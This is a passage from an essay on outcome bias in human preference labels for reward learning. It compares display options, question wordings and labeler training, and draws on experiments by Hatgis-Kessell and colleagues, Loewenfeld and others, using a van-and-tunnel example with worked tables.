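The fourth option is to show the result of the action not taken. For example, an interface might show a clip of the van taking the safe road and tell the labeler that the tunnel would have brought it out at the customer's door that day. This draws the labeler's attention to a missed gain or a narrow escape.

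| Display | Beside the tunnel clip | Beside the road clip | Does it depend on luck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 | 4 | No |
| Full spread | +10 six times in ten, −10 four times in ten | 4 every time | No |
| Another draw | +10 or −10 | 4 | Yes |
| Action not taken | 4 | +10 or −10 | Yes |

Expected values and full spreads of outcomes look the same whether the trip succeeded or failed, so they can't make the labels depend on luck. Showing another draw or the action not taken puts a random result on the screen. Showing the action not taken even adds a random result to the road clip, which had none before.

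How much another draw helps depends on how labelers use it. Suppose they average all the tunnel trips they see, compare the average with the road's 4, and choose by the logistic rule. A learner that assumes regret then draws these conclusions:

| Tunnel trips shown | Share of labels for the tunnel | Inferred lead of the tunnel over the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.4 |
| 2 | 37% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 29% | −0.9 |
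| 100 | 15% | −1.7 |
| Exact average | 12% | −2 |

Showing a single extra trip is enough for the learner to rank the road first again, although it estimates the road's lead at only about a quarter of its true size. With a hundred trips, the display in effect shows the full spread of outcomes.

The designer has to pick the extra trips at random. If the designer instead pairs every good ending with a bad one for balance, a labeler who averages the two gets 0, which is too low for a tunnel worth 2. The labeler would still get 0 even if a repair made the tunnel worth 9.

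Labelers may also contrast the trips instead of averaging them. Seeing the unlucky trip would then make them like the lucky one even more, because they would see how much worse the van could have done.

### A figure beside each clip

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that labelers use such information. They displayed either partial return or regret beside clips of their delivery game. All subjects first learned the game's rules and rewards. While they practiced, the screen showed four figures: the "score" (partial return), the "best possible score from start", the "best possible score given your moves", and the "opportunity cost" (regret), which was the difference between the two best possible scores. The researchers explained opportunity cost as the least money a player loses by taking the chosen route instead of the best one.

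Then, while labeling, one group of 39 subjects saw each clip's score and the rewards that made it up. A second group of 43 saw the two best possible scores and the opportunity cost, and the remaining 42 subjects saw only the clips. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the figures.

| Labels that agreed with | No figures | Figure on screen |
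|---|---|---|
| Lower regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Higher partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |

Without help, subjects agreed with partial return no more often than they would by chance. Subjects who saw the partial return agreed with it about three-quarters of the time, and those who saw the opportunity cost agreed with that figure equally often.

Each display produced the labels that best fit its own preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue from this that the figures did not simply teach people the game better. If one group had merely understood the rewards better, its labels should have been the easiest to predict under both models.

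More seriously, the groups judged different mixes of clips. The researchers collected labels in two stages, and in the second, one clip in every pair ended early, because a partial-return learner needs such pairs to work out the overall level of the rewards. These pairs made up 46% of the material for the group that saw scores, 41% for the group that saw opportunity costs and only 21% for the group that saw no figures.

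The mix of pairs can't account for the whole effect. Suppose the subjects without figures had agreed with partial return on every early-ending pair. To reach their overall 48.6%, they would have had to agree on 35% of the other pairs. Applying those two rates to the mix that the score group judged gives 65%, ten points below the actual 75.3%. The same calculation for regret gives 67%, nine points below the actual rate. So the display probably accounts for at least nine or ten points, and likely more, since perfect agreement on early-ending pairs is an extreme assumption.

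Showing these figures also improved learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided each group's labels into training sets of various sizes and counted how often the learned reward function led to near-optimal driving, meaning more than 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible. The partial-return learner did better with labels from people who saw scores than with labels from people who saw no figures, except at the largest size, where the two were level. Labels from people who saw opportunity costs helped the regret learner in a comparable way. The mix of clips matters more here, at least for partial return, because the group that saw scores also labeled more of the pairs that learner depends on.

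### What the experiment leaves out

Calculating an opportunity cost requires the true reward function, which the labels are collected to infer. A designer who already had it could train the van directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as a proof of concept. They then turn to training labelers and changing the question labelers are asked, neither of which requires knowing the rewards.

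A partial way around the problem is to average a physical quantity, such as delivery time. Suppose the tunnel gets the parcel there in 10 minutes if it goes well and 30 if it doesn't, while the road takes 15. Anyone with delivery records can work out that the tunnel averages 18 minutes. But an average is a fair summary only if every minute matters equally. If the customer leaves home after 12 minutes, only the tunnel can succeed, and the averages hide this. Showing the full spread of delivery times makes it visible, so that is the better choice when nobody yet knows how much each outcome matters.

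The delivery game also involved no chance, so no lucky ending could draw attention away from the figures. The researchers later added tunnels with random exits, but in that version they varied only the question.

The display would need a new formula before it could work in a game of chance. The "best possible score given your moves" adds the rewards so far to the value of the place where the clip ended. For the van, the best possible score from the start is an average of 4, by the safe road. If the tunnel trip goes well, the score given the van's moves is 10, and the opportunity cost is 4 − 10 = −6. If it goes badly, the cost is 4 − (−10) = 14. These are the changes in expected return from the first table with their signs reversed, and they mostly measure luck. A designer who copied the interface unchanged would be showing the outcome of the draw beside each clip, under a label that seems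 to judge the decision.

The correct figure is 4 − 2 = 2 for both trips. To get it, the interface has to use Q to value the action before the draw, ignoring where the van came out. The wording also needs care, because the subjects read that the best possible score was the most money the vehicle could have made from the start. In a game of chance, many people would take that to mean 10 on a day when the tunnel would have worked, which judges the choice with hindsight.

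### When the alternative has luck of its own

Showing what a rejected option would have produced puts the actual result in perspective, but Baron and Hershey's third experiment, which used roulette wheels, gives reason to doubt that it corrects people's judgments. In one pair of cases, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, then learns what the gamble would have paid. Subjects rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300, though he received $200 both times. Across all the cases where someone passed up the riskier option, ratings were 5.0 points higher on the 60-point scale when that option would have turned out badly, about half the 9.9-point effect of actual results.

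Like the van on the safe road, the man with the $200 had a certain outcome, so there was no luck in it for the subjects to respond to. The bias could arise only because they learned how the gamble would have turned out. Since all of them learned this, the ratings can't show whether hearing that the gamble would have won made the safe choice look worse or hearing that it would have lost made the choice look better.

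Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, tested evaluators who could see the results of both options. An agent chose between two lotteries for an evaluator, who then decided whether to award the agent a bonus. One lottery was better by first-order stochastic dominance, a standard that hardly anyone disputes. For any sum of money, it gave at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. But the worse lottery was more likely to pay the larger amount when both were drawn.

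The plan for a later version, *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025), shows how both can be true. In one of its lottery pairs, three events are equally likely:

| Event | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £19.98 | £1.09 |
| 2 | £10.76 | £19.53 |
| 3 | £1.54 | £10.31 |

The better lottery offers the same three prizes as the worse one with 45p added to each, but it assigns them to different events. As a result, it pays less than the worse one two times in three.

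Loewenfeld's evaluators knew which lottery the agent had chosen, but they still tended to award the bonus when that lottery had paid more than the other. This gave agents a reason to choose the worse lottery. Most agents expected to be better off with it, although only the more strategically sophisticated ones tended to choose it. (A seminar abstract by Loewenfeld describes evaluators as favoring the "dominant" lottery. This must be a slip for "dominated", because the abstract then calls the resulting incentives perverse.)

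Loewenfeld models the evaluator as mixing two comparisons. If the agent chose the better lottery, the evaluator awards the bonus when

λ × (difference in results) + (1 − λ) × (difference in value beforehand) ≥ 0

The weight λ runs from 0 for an unbiased evaluator to 1 for one who looks only at results. In events 2 and 3, the better lottery pays £8.77 less than the other, though its expected value is £0.45 higher. An evaluator who values money in proportion to its amount withholds the bonus in those events if λ is above roughly 0.05. With that little bias, the better choice earns a bonus one time in three and the worse choice two times in three.

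The same formula applies to the tunnel. A successful tunnel trip beats the road by 6 on the day, but the tunnel was worth 2 less beforehand, so the sum is 6λ − 2(1 − λ), or 8λ − 2. Anyone with a λ above 0.25 will prefer the successful tunnel trip. The 8 is the luck in the good draw and the 2 is the tunnel's regret, so a labeler with a λ of 0 judges by regret and one with a λ of 1 judges by the change in expected return. In Loewenfeld's estimates, evaluators were either fully biased or not biased at all, and those who did worse on measures of cognitive sophistication showed more bias. If labelers divide the same way, the average effect could be modest even though some labelers follow results completely.

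It can also be difficult to decide what "would have happened". In a second version of each pair of lotteries, Loewenfeld keeps the prizes and the odds but shuffles the worse lottery's prizes among the events, so that the better lottery gives the larger prize two times in three. Neither lottery has changed in value, but an evaluator who compares results will now favor the better one. A programmer who builds a display of the action not taken must similarly decide which tunnel result to pair with which road trip, and that decision could change the labels without changing the value of either route.

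The thesis establishes that showing both results does not eliminate outcome bias, but not that seeing the second result made Loewenfeld's evaluators more biased. The 2025 plan compares people who see both results with people who decide before seeing either. Nobody sees the chosen lottery's result alone, so the plan cannot isolate the effect of the second result. The 2025 version also lets evaluators review a summary of their decisions and revise some of them, which should help to distinguish a mistake from a considered view. Its registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (Loewenfeld, 2025), lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

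### Other people's results

The closest available evidence on showing another draw comes from Gillenkirch and Velthuis (2022), who found in *Subjective Evaluations of Risk Taking Decisions* that comparisons with other people's results can increase outcome bias. In their experiments, clients let someone else choose between a riskier and a safer lottery with the same average payoff. The chooser knew which kind the client preferred. The client saw the choice and the result, then rated the chooser from 1 to 7. Some clients also saw a ranking of what every client in their group had won. Each client's result came from a separate draw, so the ranking gave no information about whether the chooser had done a good job.

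In the version where ratings determined the choosers' pay, clients without the ranking rated choosers 1.78 points higher after above-average results than after below-average ones. With the ranking, the gap grew to 2.64. When ratings had no effect on pay, the ranking made no difference (1.72 without it and 1.71 with it). In a third version, where ratings affected pay but clients couldn't see the choice, the ranking again increased the reward for good luck, widening the gap between ratings after high and middling results from 1.14 to 2.02.

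It isn't obvious which version a labeling job resembles. Labels determine how the van will drive, but nobody's pay depends on them. The ranking also mixed results from both lotteries, and a ranking encourages people to compare more than a second clip would. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that people will average the draws they see. They also raise a concern about ordinary labeling sessions, because a person who watches fifty tunnel trips in an afternoon can rank them without any help from the interface.

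### Where a comparison does cancel luck

When luck affects every available action equally, showing the result of the action not taken helps labelers judge the choice. Suppose a van can take either a safe road, worth 4 in clear weather, or a hill road, worth 1, and snow takes 8 off both. On a snowy day the safe road gives −4, which looks like a bad choice beside a clip from a clear day. Showing that the hill road would have given −7 on the same day reveals that the safe road was 3 better, just as it would have been in clear weather.

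Luck in the tunnel doesn't cancel out when the two routes are compared, because it affects only one of them. The same is true of the gamble the man turned down and of Loewenfeld's lotteries. A designer who wants to show the outcome of the action not taken should therefore ask whether chance affects the situation both actions share or only one of the actions. A simulator can replay the same weather and traffic for both routes and average over chance events that would affect only one.

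On present evidence, an expected value is the best thing to show beside a clip, if it can be calculated. It is unaffected by luck in the clip, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people follow a computed figure even without instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would still follow it when the clip beside it shows a lucky ending. When the value of each outcome is unknown, the natural substitute is the full spread of possible outcomes with their odds. This is less likely to counteract a visible ending, since stated odds did little to stop the outcome from swaying Baron and Hershey's subjects, so it works better as a caption to a clip that stops before the ending. Showing a single alternative result is riskier because it may give labelers another chance outcome to react to. In the foregone gamble, this happened even though the decision had a certain payoff.

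### Estimates instead of true values

In practice, the figures would have to come from a simulator or a learned model. A simulator can send the van into the tunnel many times and count the outcomes, which gives their full spread without anyone having to know the rewards. These counts are also subject to chance. If the true success rate is 60%, ten simulated trips will still include at least eight successes about 17% of the time, which would put the tunnel above its break-even rate of 70%. With a hundred trips, the chance of more than 70 successes is under 2%.

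Such errors partly cancel over many labels if the interface runs new simulations for every clip, because some displays will be too favorable to the tunnel and others too harsh. If it runs the simulations once and reuses the figure for the whole project, the same error affects every label.

Errors in the simulator never cancel out. If it puts the tunnel's success rate at 75%, the tunnel appears to be worth 5, which is 1 more than the road, and labelers who follow the display choose it 73% of the time. A regret learner fits those labels perfectly and estimates that the tunnel is 1 better than the road, when it is really 2 worse. Training then makes the van choose tunnels more often, and in general favors whatever the simulator overrates. The labels would look excellent by the usual checks, because labelers who follow the same display agree with each other.

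When a trip continues beyond the tunnel, the simulator needs a rule for how the van drives afterward. If it uses the half-trained van's own driving, a good exit will look poor on the display whenever the van can't yet make use of it.

A learned model can supply values as well as odds, but it has to get them from earlier labels, and that creates a loop. Suppose labelers give weight w to the displayed lead and the rest to their own judgment:

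lead in the labels = w × (displayed lead) + (1 − w) × (labeler's own view)

Suppose a model wrongly puts the tunnel 1 ahead of the road, and labelers would correctly put it 2 behind. If w is 0.5, the first batch of labels puts the tunnel 0.5 behind, which is already the right ranking. If w is 0.9, the first batch still puts it 0.7 ahead, and the road moves ahead only after four batches, assuming each new model learns only from the latest batch and supplies the next display. If w is 1, the error never goes away, because the labels only repeat what the model already contained.

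No one has measured w for a display like this, but results from the delivery game suggest it could be large. Partial return and regret can favor different clips in the same pair, and people's agreement with whichever measure was on the screen rose to about 75%. The experiment gives no reason to think people would resist a wrong figure.

A designer can limit the damage by displaying simulated events without estimated values. This keeps an earlier model's mistakes about what people want out of the labels, though mistakes about the odds can still get in. It would also help to hide the display for a random sample of pairs and compare the labels made with and without it, to see how much they depend on the estimates. The designer can also check the simulator against the real endings, even if labelers never see them. If the display shows success in 75 out of 100 tunnel trips but only 60 out of 100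 recorded trips succeed, the simulator needs fixing before labeling continues.

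## The case for asking about the decision

The easiest remedy is to change one line of text on the screen. The labeler still watches the whole clip, including the van coming out of the tunnel, but the screen might ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Nobody has to find the point where chance acts, as they would to truncate the clip, or calculate odds or values for a counterfactual display. The designer can use clips that the project has already recorded and can easily try several wordings.

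Unlike the other remedies, an action-quality question also addresses what labelers think their job is. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants believed that outcomes should count when judging a decision. A labeler with that view who reads "Which path do you prefer?" has good reason to count the tunnel exit, and a clearer question might be enough to prevent that. It would probably help less with people who agree that outcomes shouldn't count but respond to them anyway, like the seven students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment.

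If a question isn't enough, the designer can also train labelers before they start, with explanations, practice pairs and feedback.

### How much a question has to change

Loewenfeld's weight λ, which runs from 0 for a labeler who judges only the decision to 1 for one who judges only the result, gives a sense of what the question has to achieve. The tunnel's lead over the road is 8λ − 2 after a good exit and −12λ − 2 after a bad one. Weighting the resulting probabilities by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the tunnel's share of the labels. A learner that assumes regret then draws these conclusions:

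| Weight on results (λ) | Share of labels for the tunnel | Inferred lead of the tunnel over the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 53% | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 46% | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | 30% | −0.8 |
| 0 | 12% | −2 |

The learner ranks the road first once λ, the weight labelers give to results, drops below about 0.45. If labelers start out judging entirely by results, a question that halves λ to 0.5 still leaves the learner choosing the tunnel. If they start at 0.5, a question that lowers λ to 0.4 is enough to change the route. A small effect can therefore matter, but only when the bias is already moderate.

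### Four experiments on wording and training

After their experiment with figures on the screen, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran four more in which the interface didn't need access to the rewards. Two changed the question, and two trained the labelers. The table shows the share of labels that agreed with the researchers' target preference model.

| Experiment | Target | Neutral group | Group steered toward the target |
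|---|---|---|---|
| Question, no chance | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question, no chance | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
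| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Each group had nine or ten people, who compared about 50 pairs each. Within an experiment, all the groups judged the same pairs, so the mix of clips can't explain the differences between groups, as it could in the earlier experiment. The small groups are a bigger concern, because in a group of ten, one person whose agreement is 40 points below everyone else's lowers the average by 4 points. The researchers' statistical tests also treat every label as independent, although labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

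### Three questions in a game without luck

The first wording experiment used the original delivery game. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten points, a statistically significant change. But people still looked ahead, and whichever question they were asked, they tended to favor the clip that left the van in a better position.

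Asking about decision-making made no measurable difference. Agreement with regret was 69.9% with the neutral question and 68.7% with the decision-making question, a difference well within the range of chance. (The paper's summary of results marks this as a slight improvement, although agreement fell.) Since people already agreed with regret that often when asked the neutral question, "prefer" and "better decision-making" may have meant much the same to them.

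This experiment couldn't have shown whether the question reduces outcome bias, because luck didn't affect the outcomes. A labeler who judged only by the outcome would have given the same answers as one who judged the driving.

The researchers did little testing of the questions' wording. They proposed questions, narrowed them to three for each target and chose the winners by a ranked vote among themselves. One losing question was which path an expert would be more likely to take. Labelers might have responded to it quite differently, since it gives them a person to imagine instead of an abstract standard.

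The learned rewards favored the targeted questions more clearly than the agreement figures did. With either targeted question, a learner that assumed the matching preference model reached near-optimal driving more often than it did with labels from the neutral question. This is puzzling for regret, because the targeted labels agreed with regret no more often than the neutral ones did. Both results could be right, because agreement weights every pair equally, while some pairs are much more informative to the learner than others. But the training sets were repeated random slices of the same few hundred labels from nine people. They show how a learner fares with different parts of those labels, but not whether nine other people would produce equally useful ones.

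### The same question with random tunnels

The second wording experiment added tunnels with random exits, with no extra penalty for using them. Entering one was a good bet far from the destination, where a lucky exit could save many moves, and a bad bet close to it. On the map labelers saw, the two leftmost tunnels were worth entering and the two rightmost weren't. Because the exits were random, labelers could now see outcomes that didn't match the quality of the choice.

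Asking ten people the question about decision-making had no significant effect. Their labels agreed with regret 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the neutral question, though the cross-entropy loss showed a very slightly better fit with regret (p = 0.41). The two measures can differ because agreement counts only which clip the labeler picked, while the loss also depends on how strongly the model favored the other clip.

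Even if the roughly 500 labels in each group were independent, the margin of error on the 4.7-point drop would be about 6 points either way. The question might have helped a little or done some harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely. The published percentages also combine all the pairs, but outcome bias can arise only in pairs where a van enters a tunnel. If such pairs were a small minority, a real effect on them might barely have changed the average.

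Another ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers chose this wording to draw attention to the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, which together make up the change in expected return. Agreement with that target rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, and the change in fit was not significant (p = 0.88). But the labels fit *regret* significantly better than the neutral group's labels did. The paper's main text gives p < 0.05 for this difference, and an appendix gives p < 0.01.

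The question about decisions didn't clearly move people toward judging decisions, but a question about something else did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this effect unintended and suggest trying other wordings. One possible explanation is that "to start with" makes labelers imagine choosing a path before anyone knows where the tunnel leads, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" has them look back after the trip is over. If so, a designer might do better with a question such as "If the van had to make this trip again tomorrow, which choice should it make?" This is a guess based on an unplanned result from ten people, and it needs its own experiment.

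A learner that assumed labels reflect the change in expected return reached near-optimal driving more often with labels from the "start with" question than with labels from the neutral question. For a regret learner, the decision-making question did better than the neutral question with larger training sets and the same or worse with smaller ones.

### Teaching labelers a rule

Training gives labelers a procedure to follow, so they don't have to interpret a phrase. In the first training experiment, everyone learned the rules and rewards of the delivery game. One group then learned to judge clips by partial return, which the researchers called the "score so far". This group calculated it for three clips and received feedback on their answers.

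They then labeled six practice pairs without guidance. The researchers next told them to choose the path with the higher score so far, took them through a detailed example, and gave them six more pairs with feedback. They then warned the group against mistakes such as choosing a van because it might earn more later, and gave them a final six pairs with feedback. In some practice pairs, partial return and regret favored different clips. For the real labels, the group used a map that hadn't appeared in the practice pairs and received no feedback.

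The regret group went through the same stages with a different quantity. They first learned about the score so far, then the "biggest possible score increase", which is the most the van could still earn from where the clip ended. Adding the two gave the "biggest possible final score", and they learned to choose the clip where that total was higher. They didn't have to subtract the value of the starting point, because both clips in a pair started in the same place.

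Both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time, almost the same rate as people who saw the figures on the screen. This was 6.6 points higher than the neutral group for regret and nearly 22 points higher for partial return. However, the groups also differed in the question they answered during the real task. The trained groups answered one that named their rule, such as which path had the highest score so far, while the neutral group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore tests training and a matching question together.

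Trained labelers also seemed to find regret the more natural rule. When they rated how often they agreed with what they had learned, the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). A designer who wants labels based on regret is therefore at least asking people to apply a standard they usually agree with.

### Why the lesson needs rewriting for a game of chance

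The regret lesson worked in a game without luck, but in the tunnel example it would have the same flaw as the opportunity-cost display. The highest possible final score depends on where the van came out, so a labeler who applied the rule perfectly would choose the tunnel every time it succeeded.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this version because it is simpler to teach and gives the same answer as regret when nothing is random. A version for games with random outcomes would have to teach labelers to value the choice before the draw, by asking what the van would earn on average if it entered the tunnel many times. The practice pairs would have to include bad choices that turned out well and good choices that turned out badly, with feedback that rewards labelers for judging the choice rather than its outcome. No one seems to have tried this with preference labels, so the gain from 68.8%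 to 75.4% shows that people can learn a rule but doesn't show that training stops luck from influencing their labels.

### What training did to the learned rewards

A regret learner trained on the regret group's labels drove near-optimally more often than one trained on the neutral group's labels. A partial-return learner trained on the partial-return group's labels drove poorly, even though that group had followed its rule just as faithfully.

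The choice of clips was at least part of the cause. Suppose both clips in a pair contain three moves. Adding 2 to the reward for every move adds 6 to both totals and leaves every label unchanged. The learner then can't distinguish a game where the reward for each move is -1 from one where it is +1, and in the second game the van may get the highest total by driving around forever without delivering anything. Pairs in which one clip reaches the end of the trip early can distinguish the two games, because adding 2 per move changes their totals by different amounts. Only 72 of the 500 pairs were like this.

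To check this explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached its destination early, and had a computer label them by partial return. The partial-return learner then reached near-optimal driving more often with every group's labels and at every training-set size. The learner therefore needs clips that contain the right information as well as labelers who follow the intended rule.

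### Moving to a new game

A real project can't train labelers on the task itself in this way, because giving feedback on a practice pair requires knowing the rewards. It would have to use a practice game with known rewards and rely on the lesson carrying over. The fourth experiment tested this by training people on the delivery game and then having them label clips from a game about a spaceship traveling to Earth. The new game looked different and had different rewards. For example, the penalty for each ordinary move was 5 instead of 1, and the penalty for crossing an asteroid field was 15.

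The partial-return rule carried over well, with agreement rising from 60.0% in the neutral group to 86.3% in the trained one. The regret rule didn't carry over, with agreement of 72.9% and 72.6% in the same two groups. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people. They also note that untrained labelers already leaned toward regret, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

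Partial return may also be easier to transfer to new maps because it only requires adding up what happens on the screen. To work out the highest possible final score, a labeler has to find the best route from wherever the clip ends, and practice on one map helps only a little with finding routes on another. If the game involves chance, the labeler would have to find the best route from each place the clip could have ended and average the resulting scores.

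In both cases, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behavior more often than rewards learned from the neutral group's labels. As with the decision-making question, the result for regret came without any increase in agreement, so it is weak evidence that the training worked. The test was also easier than a real project would be, because subjects learned the spaceship game's rewards before labeling, while labelers in practice would have to decide for themselves what matters.

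### Clients who knew exactly what their adviser did

These experiments measured how well labels fit a preference model, not how much a visible result sways someone asked to judge a decision. König-Kersting and colleagues tested that effect directly in experiments on investment advice.

In one, 297 people recruited online imagined that a financial adviser had divided $10,000 of their money between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset lost everything two times in three and gained 250% one time in three. Participants knew these odds and knew exactly how much the adviser had put at risk. Some rated their satisfaction with the decision without learning the result. The others learned the result and answered two separate questions, one about the decision and one about the outcome. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings of the decision were:

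| Amount at risk | Result unknown | Investment succeeded | Investment failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4.39 | 5.58 | 4.54 |
| $8,500 | 2.39 | 4.85 | 1.73 |

When asked separately about the outcome and the decision, people distinguished between them to some extent. Success raised satisfaction with the outcome by 2.9 points for the small investment and 5.2 for the large one, compared with 1.0 and 3.1 points for the decision. But 3.1 points is more than half the length of the scale, and the decision was the same whether the investment succeeded or failed.

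People who didn't know the result disliked the large gamble. But those who saw it succeed rated it 4.85, slightly higher than the 4.54 that others gave the cautious investment after seeing it fail. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody compared the two directly, but this pattern would send the van into the tunnel. The column for unknown results also helps show whether the bias comes from success raising ratings or failure lowering them, which Baron and Hershey's design left open. Here, success caused most of the bias. It raised ratings of the large gamble by 2.5 points, while failure lowered them by only 0.7.

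The experiment is a limited test of the remedy because it measured satisfaction with a decision, which isn't quite the same as the decision's quality. A client who has just made money may well feel satisfied even with a poor decision. Also, no group saw the result and gave a single overall rating, so the data can't show how much the separate questions helped.

In another experiment, which used real money, each client first chose one of five investment styles, from very conservative to aggressive growth, and an adviser then invested for them. Before rating the adviser's decision, the client saw the chosen style, the amount the adviser had invested, and the result. On a scale from −2 to 2, clients whose adviser had ignored their wishes and made money gave an average rating of 1.1, significantly higher than the 0.6 from clients whose adviser had followed their wishes and lost money. Whether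 the adviser had followed instructions made a clear difference to the ratings only when the investment failed.

This makes a remedy based on wording look less promising. These clients had chosen their own standard for a good decision and had it in front of them when they answered. A labeler who reads "Which path reflects better decision-making?" has less guidance. Unlike a hired labeler, the clients had their own money at stake, but the participants in the online experiment had no money at stake and showed the bias too.

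Withholding the result worked much better. In a third experiment, 67 pairs of students played five rounds as client and adviser, and the client could reward the adviser with up to 100 points after each investment. Clients who saw the result first gave an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. Clients who had to decide before seeing it gave an average of 18.7 points when the investment had succeeded and 18.9 when it had failed.

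Designers can still use an action-quality question, since it is easy to add, but they have little reason to rely on it while the clip shows the ending. It makes more sense alongside a truncated clip, where it can remind labelers to weigh the odds in the caption instead of guessing how the trip ended.

### Grading reasoning step by step

Language models are already commonly trained with one kind of action-quality label, in which graders mark the individual steps of a written solution, not just its final answer. Most of these labels come from human graders or from the outcomes of sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses a computer proof checker instead. Human graders often know the right answer. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), math experts graded 1,860 steps with the official solutions available. Graders for the earlier *Solving math word problems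 with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) saw a reference solution. Those for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) saw the correct final answer but not the worked solution, to avoid biasing them toward one method. Knowing the answer can help a grader notice a misunderstanding, but it means the grades aren't blind to the result. Math offers some protection because a grader can check whether a step follows from the ones before it, whereas judging a van's decision to enter a tunnel always involves weighing the odds.

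## The case for keeping outcomes in view

In the tunnel example so far, someone knows how often the tunnel works. When nobody does, the way a trip ends is evidence about that rate, and hiding the ending from labelers withholds that evidence.

### What one trip reveals about the tunnel

Suppose the tunnel succeeds either 60% or 90% of the time, and the labeler considers the two equally likely. The rewards are still +10 and −10, and the safe road still gives 4. The tunnel is worth 2 at 60% and 8 at 90%, so before seeing any trips the labeler should value it at 5 and prefer it to the road.

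Then the labeler watches a trip fail. Failures happen 40% of the time in the worse tunnel and 10% of the time in the better one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

P(90% tunnel, after a failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

value of the tunnel = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

The tunnel is now worth less than the road, so a rational labeler changes sides.

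| Trips the labeler has seen | Chance that it is the 90% tunnel | Value of the tunnel | Lead over the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| One success | 60% | 5.6 | +1.6 |
| One failure | 20% | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| One of each | 27% | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Six successes, four failures | 4% | 2.3 | −1.7 |

If every clip stops before the ending, the labeler is always in the top row. Suppose the tunnel is the 60% kind. Labelers who see truncated clips without odds will pick it 73% of the time, and a learner that assumes regret will rate it 1 above the road when it should be 2 below, however many labels it gets.

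Showing endings helps mostly because labelers remember them. Labelers who each see only one trip and respond rationally still give the 60% tunnel about 62% of the labels. A labeler who has watched ten typical trips puts the tunnel 1.7 behind the road, which is close to the truth. Visible endings therefore help little when each labeler sees only a few clips, unless the interface also shows a running tally of the endings.

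Learning justifies only a limited response to each result. The tunnel's lead should be 2.4 points higher after one success than after one failure. For a labeler who judges only by results, it is 20 points higher (+6 rather than −14). On Loewenfeld's scale, where λ is the weight a person gives to results, the rational response is a λ of about 0.12. After ten trips, the next result should make a difference of only about 0.3 points. When labelers know the odds, it should make no difference, yet people still respond to luck even then. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) found this again in a sample of more than 2,000.

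### A good action and a good choice

After a failed trip, the labeler can ask whether the van should take the tunnel tomorrow. It should not, because the tunnel now looks worth 3.2. The labeler can also ask whether entering was a good choice for a driver who knew only that the odds were 60% or 90%. It was, because the tunnel was worth 5 given that information.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case from Frank Jackson. A physician can prescribe drug A, which will relieve a skin complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill, and the physician can't tell which is which. In one sense, the physician ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In another, the physician ought to prescribe A, and would deserve blame for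 prescribing B even if B turned out to be the cure. If the drugs work the same way in everyone, a physician who gambles on B and cures the patient has still made a terrible choice, but the next patient should get B because it is now known to be the cure.

A learner that assumes labels reflect regret needs labels about tomorrow's trip, because regret depends on the tunnel's real odds, whatever anyone believed about them at the time. A labeler who judges only by what the driver could have known will keep putting the tunnel 1 ahead, however many trips fail. The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" encourages that kind of judgment. Asking which choice the van should make tomorrow lets the labeler use what the outcomes revealed.

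The driver may also know more than the labeler. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that jurors can reasonably treat an accident as evidence of what a manufacturer knew, provided that the manufacturer was in a position to know the danger and can't or won't reveal everything. Sanchirico uses two urns to show how a later event can be evidence of what someone knew earlier. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other holds 25 red and 75 black. A coin flip selects an urn, and an insider privately sees one ball from it. An outsider then sees a second draw, which is red. This raises the chance that the urn is mostly red from 50% to 75%, so the chance that the insider saw a red ball rises from 50% to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

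A van that has driven through the tunnel thousands of times may likewise have data on the odds that the labeler lacks. If the van would enter a tunnel whether the odds were good or bad, a failure raises the chance that it took a bad bet from 50% to 80%.

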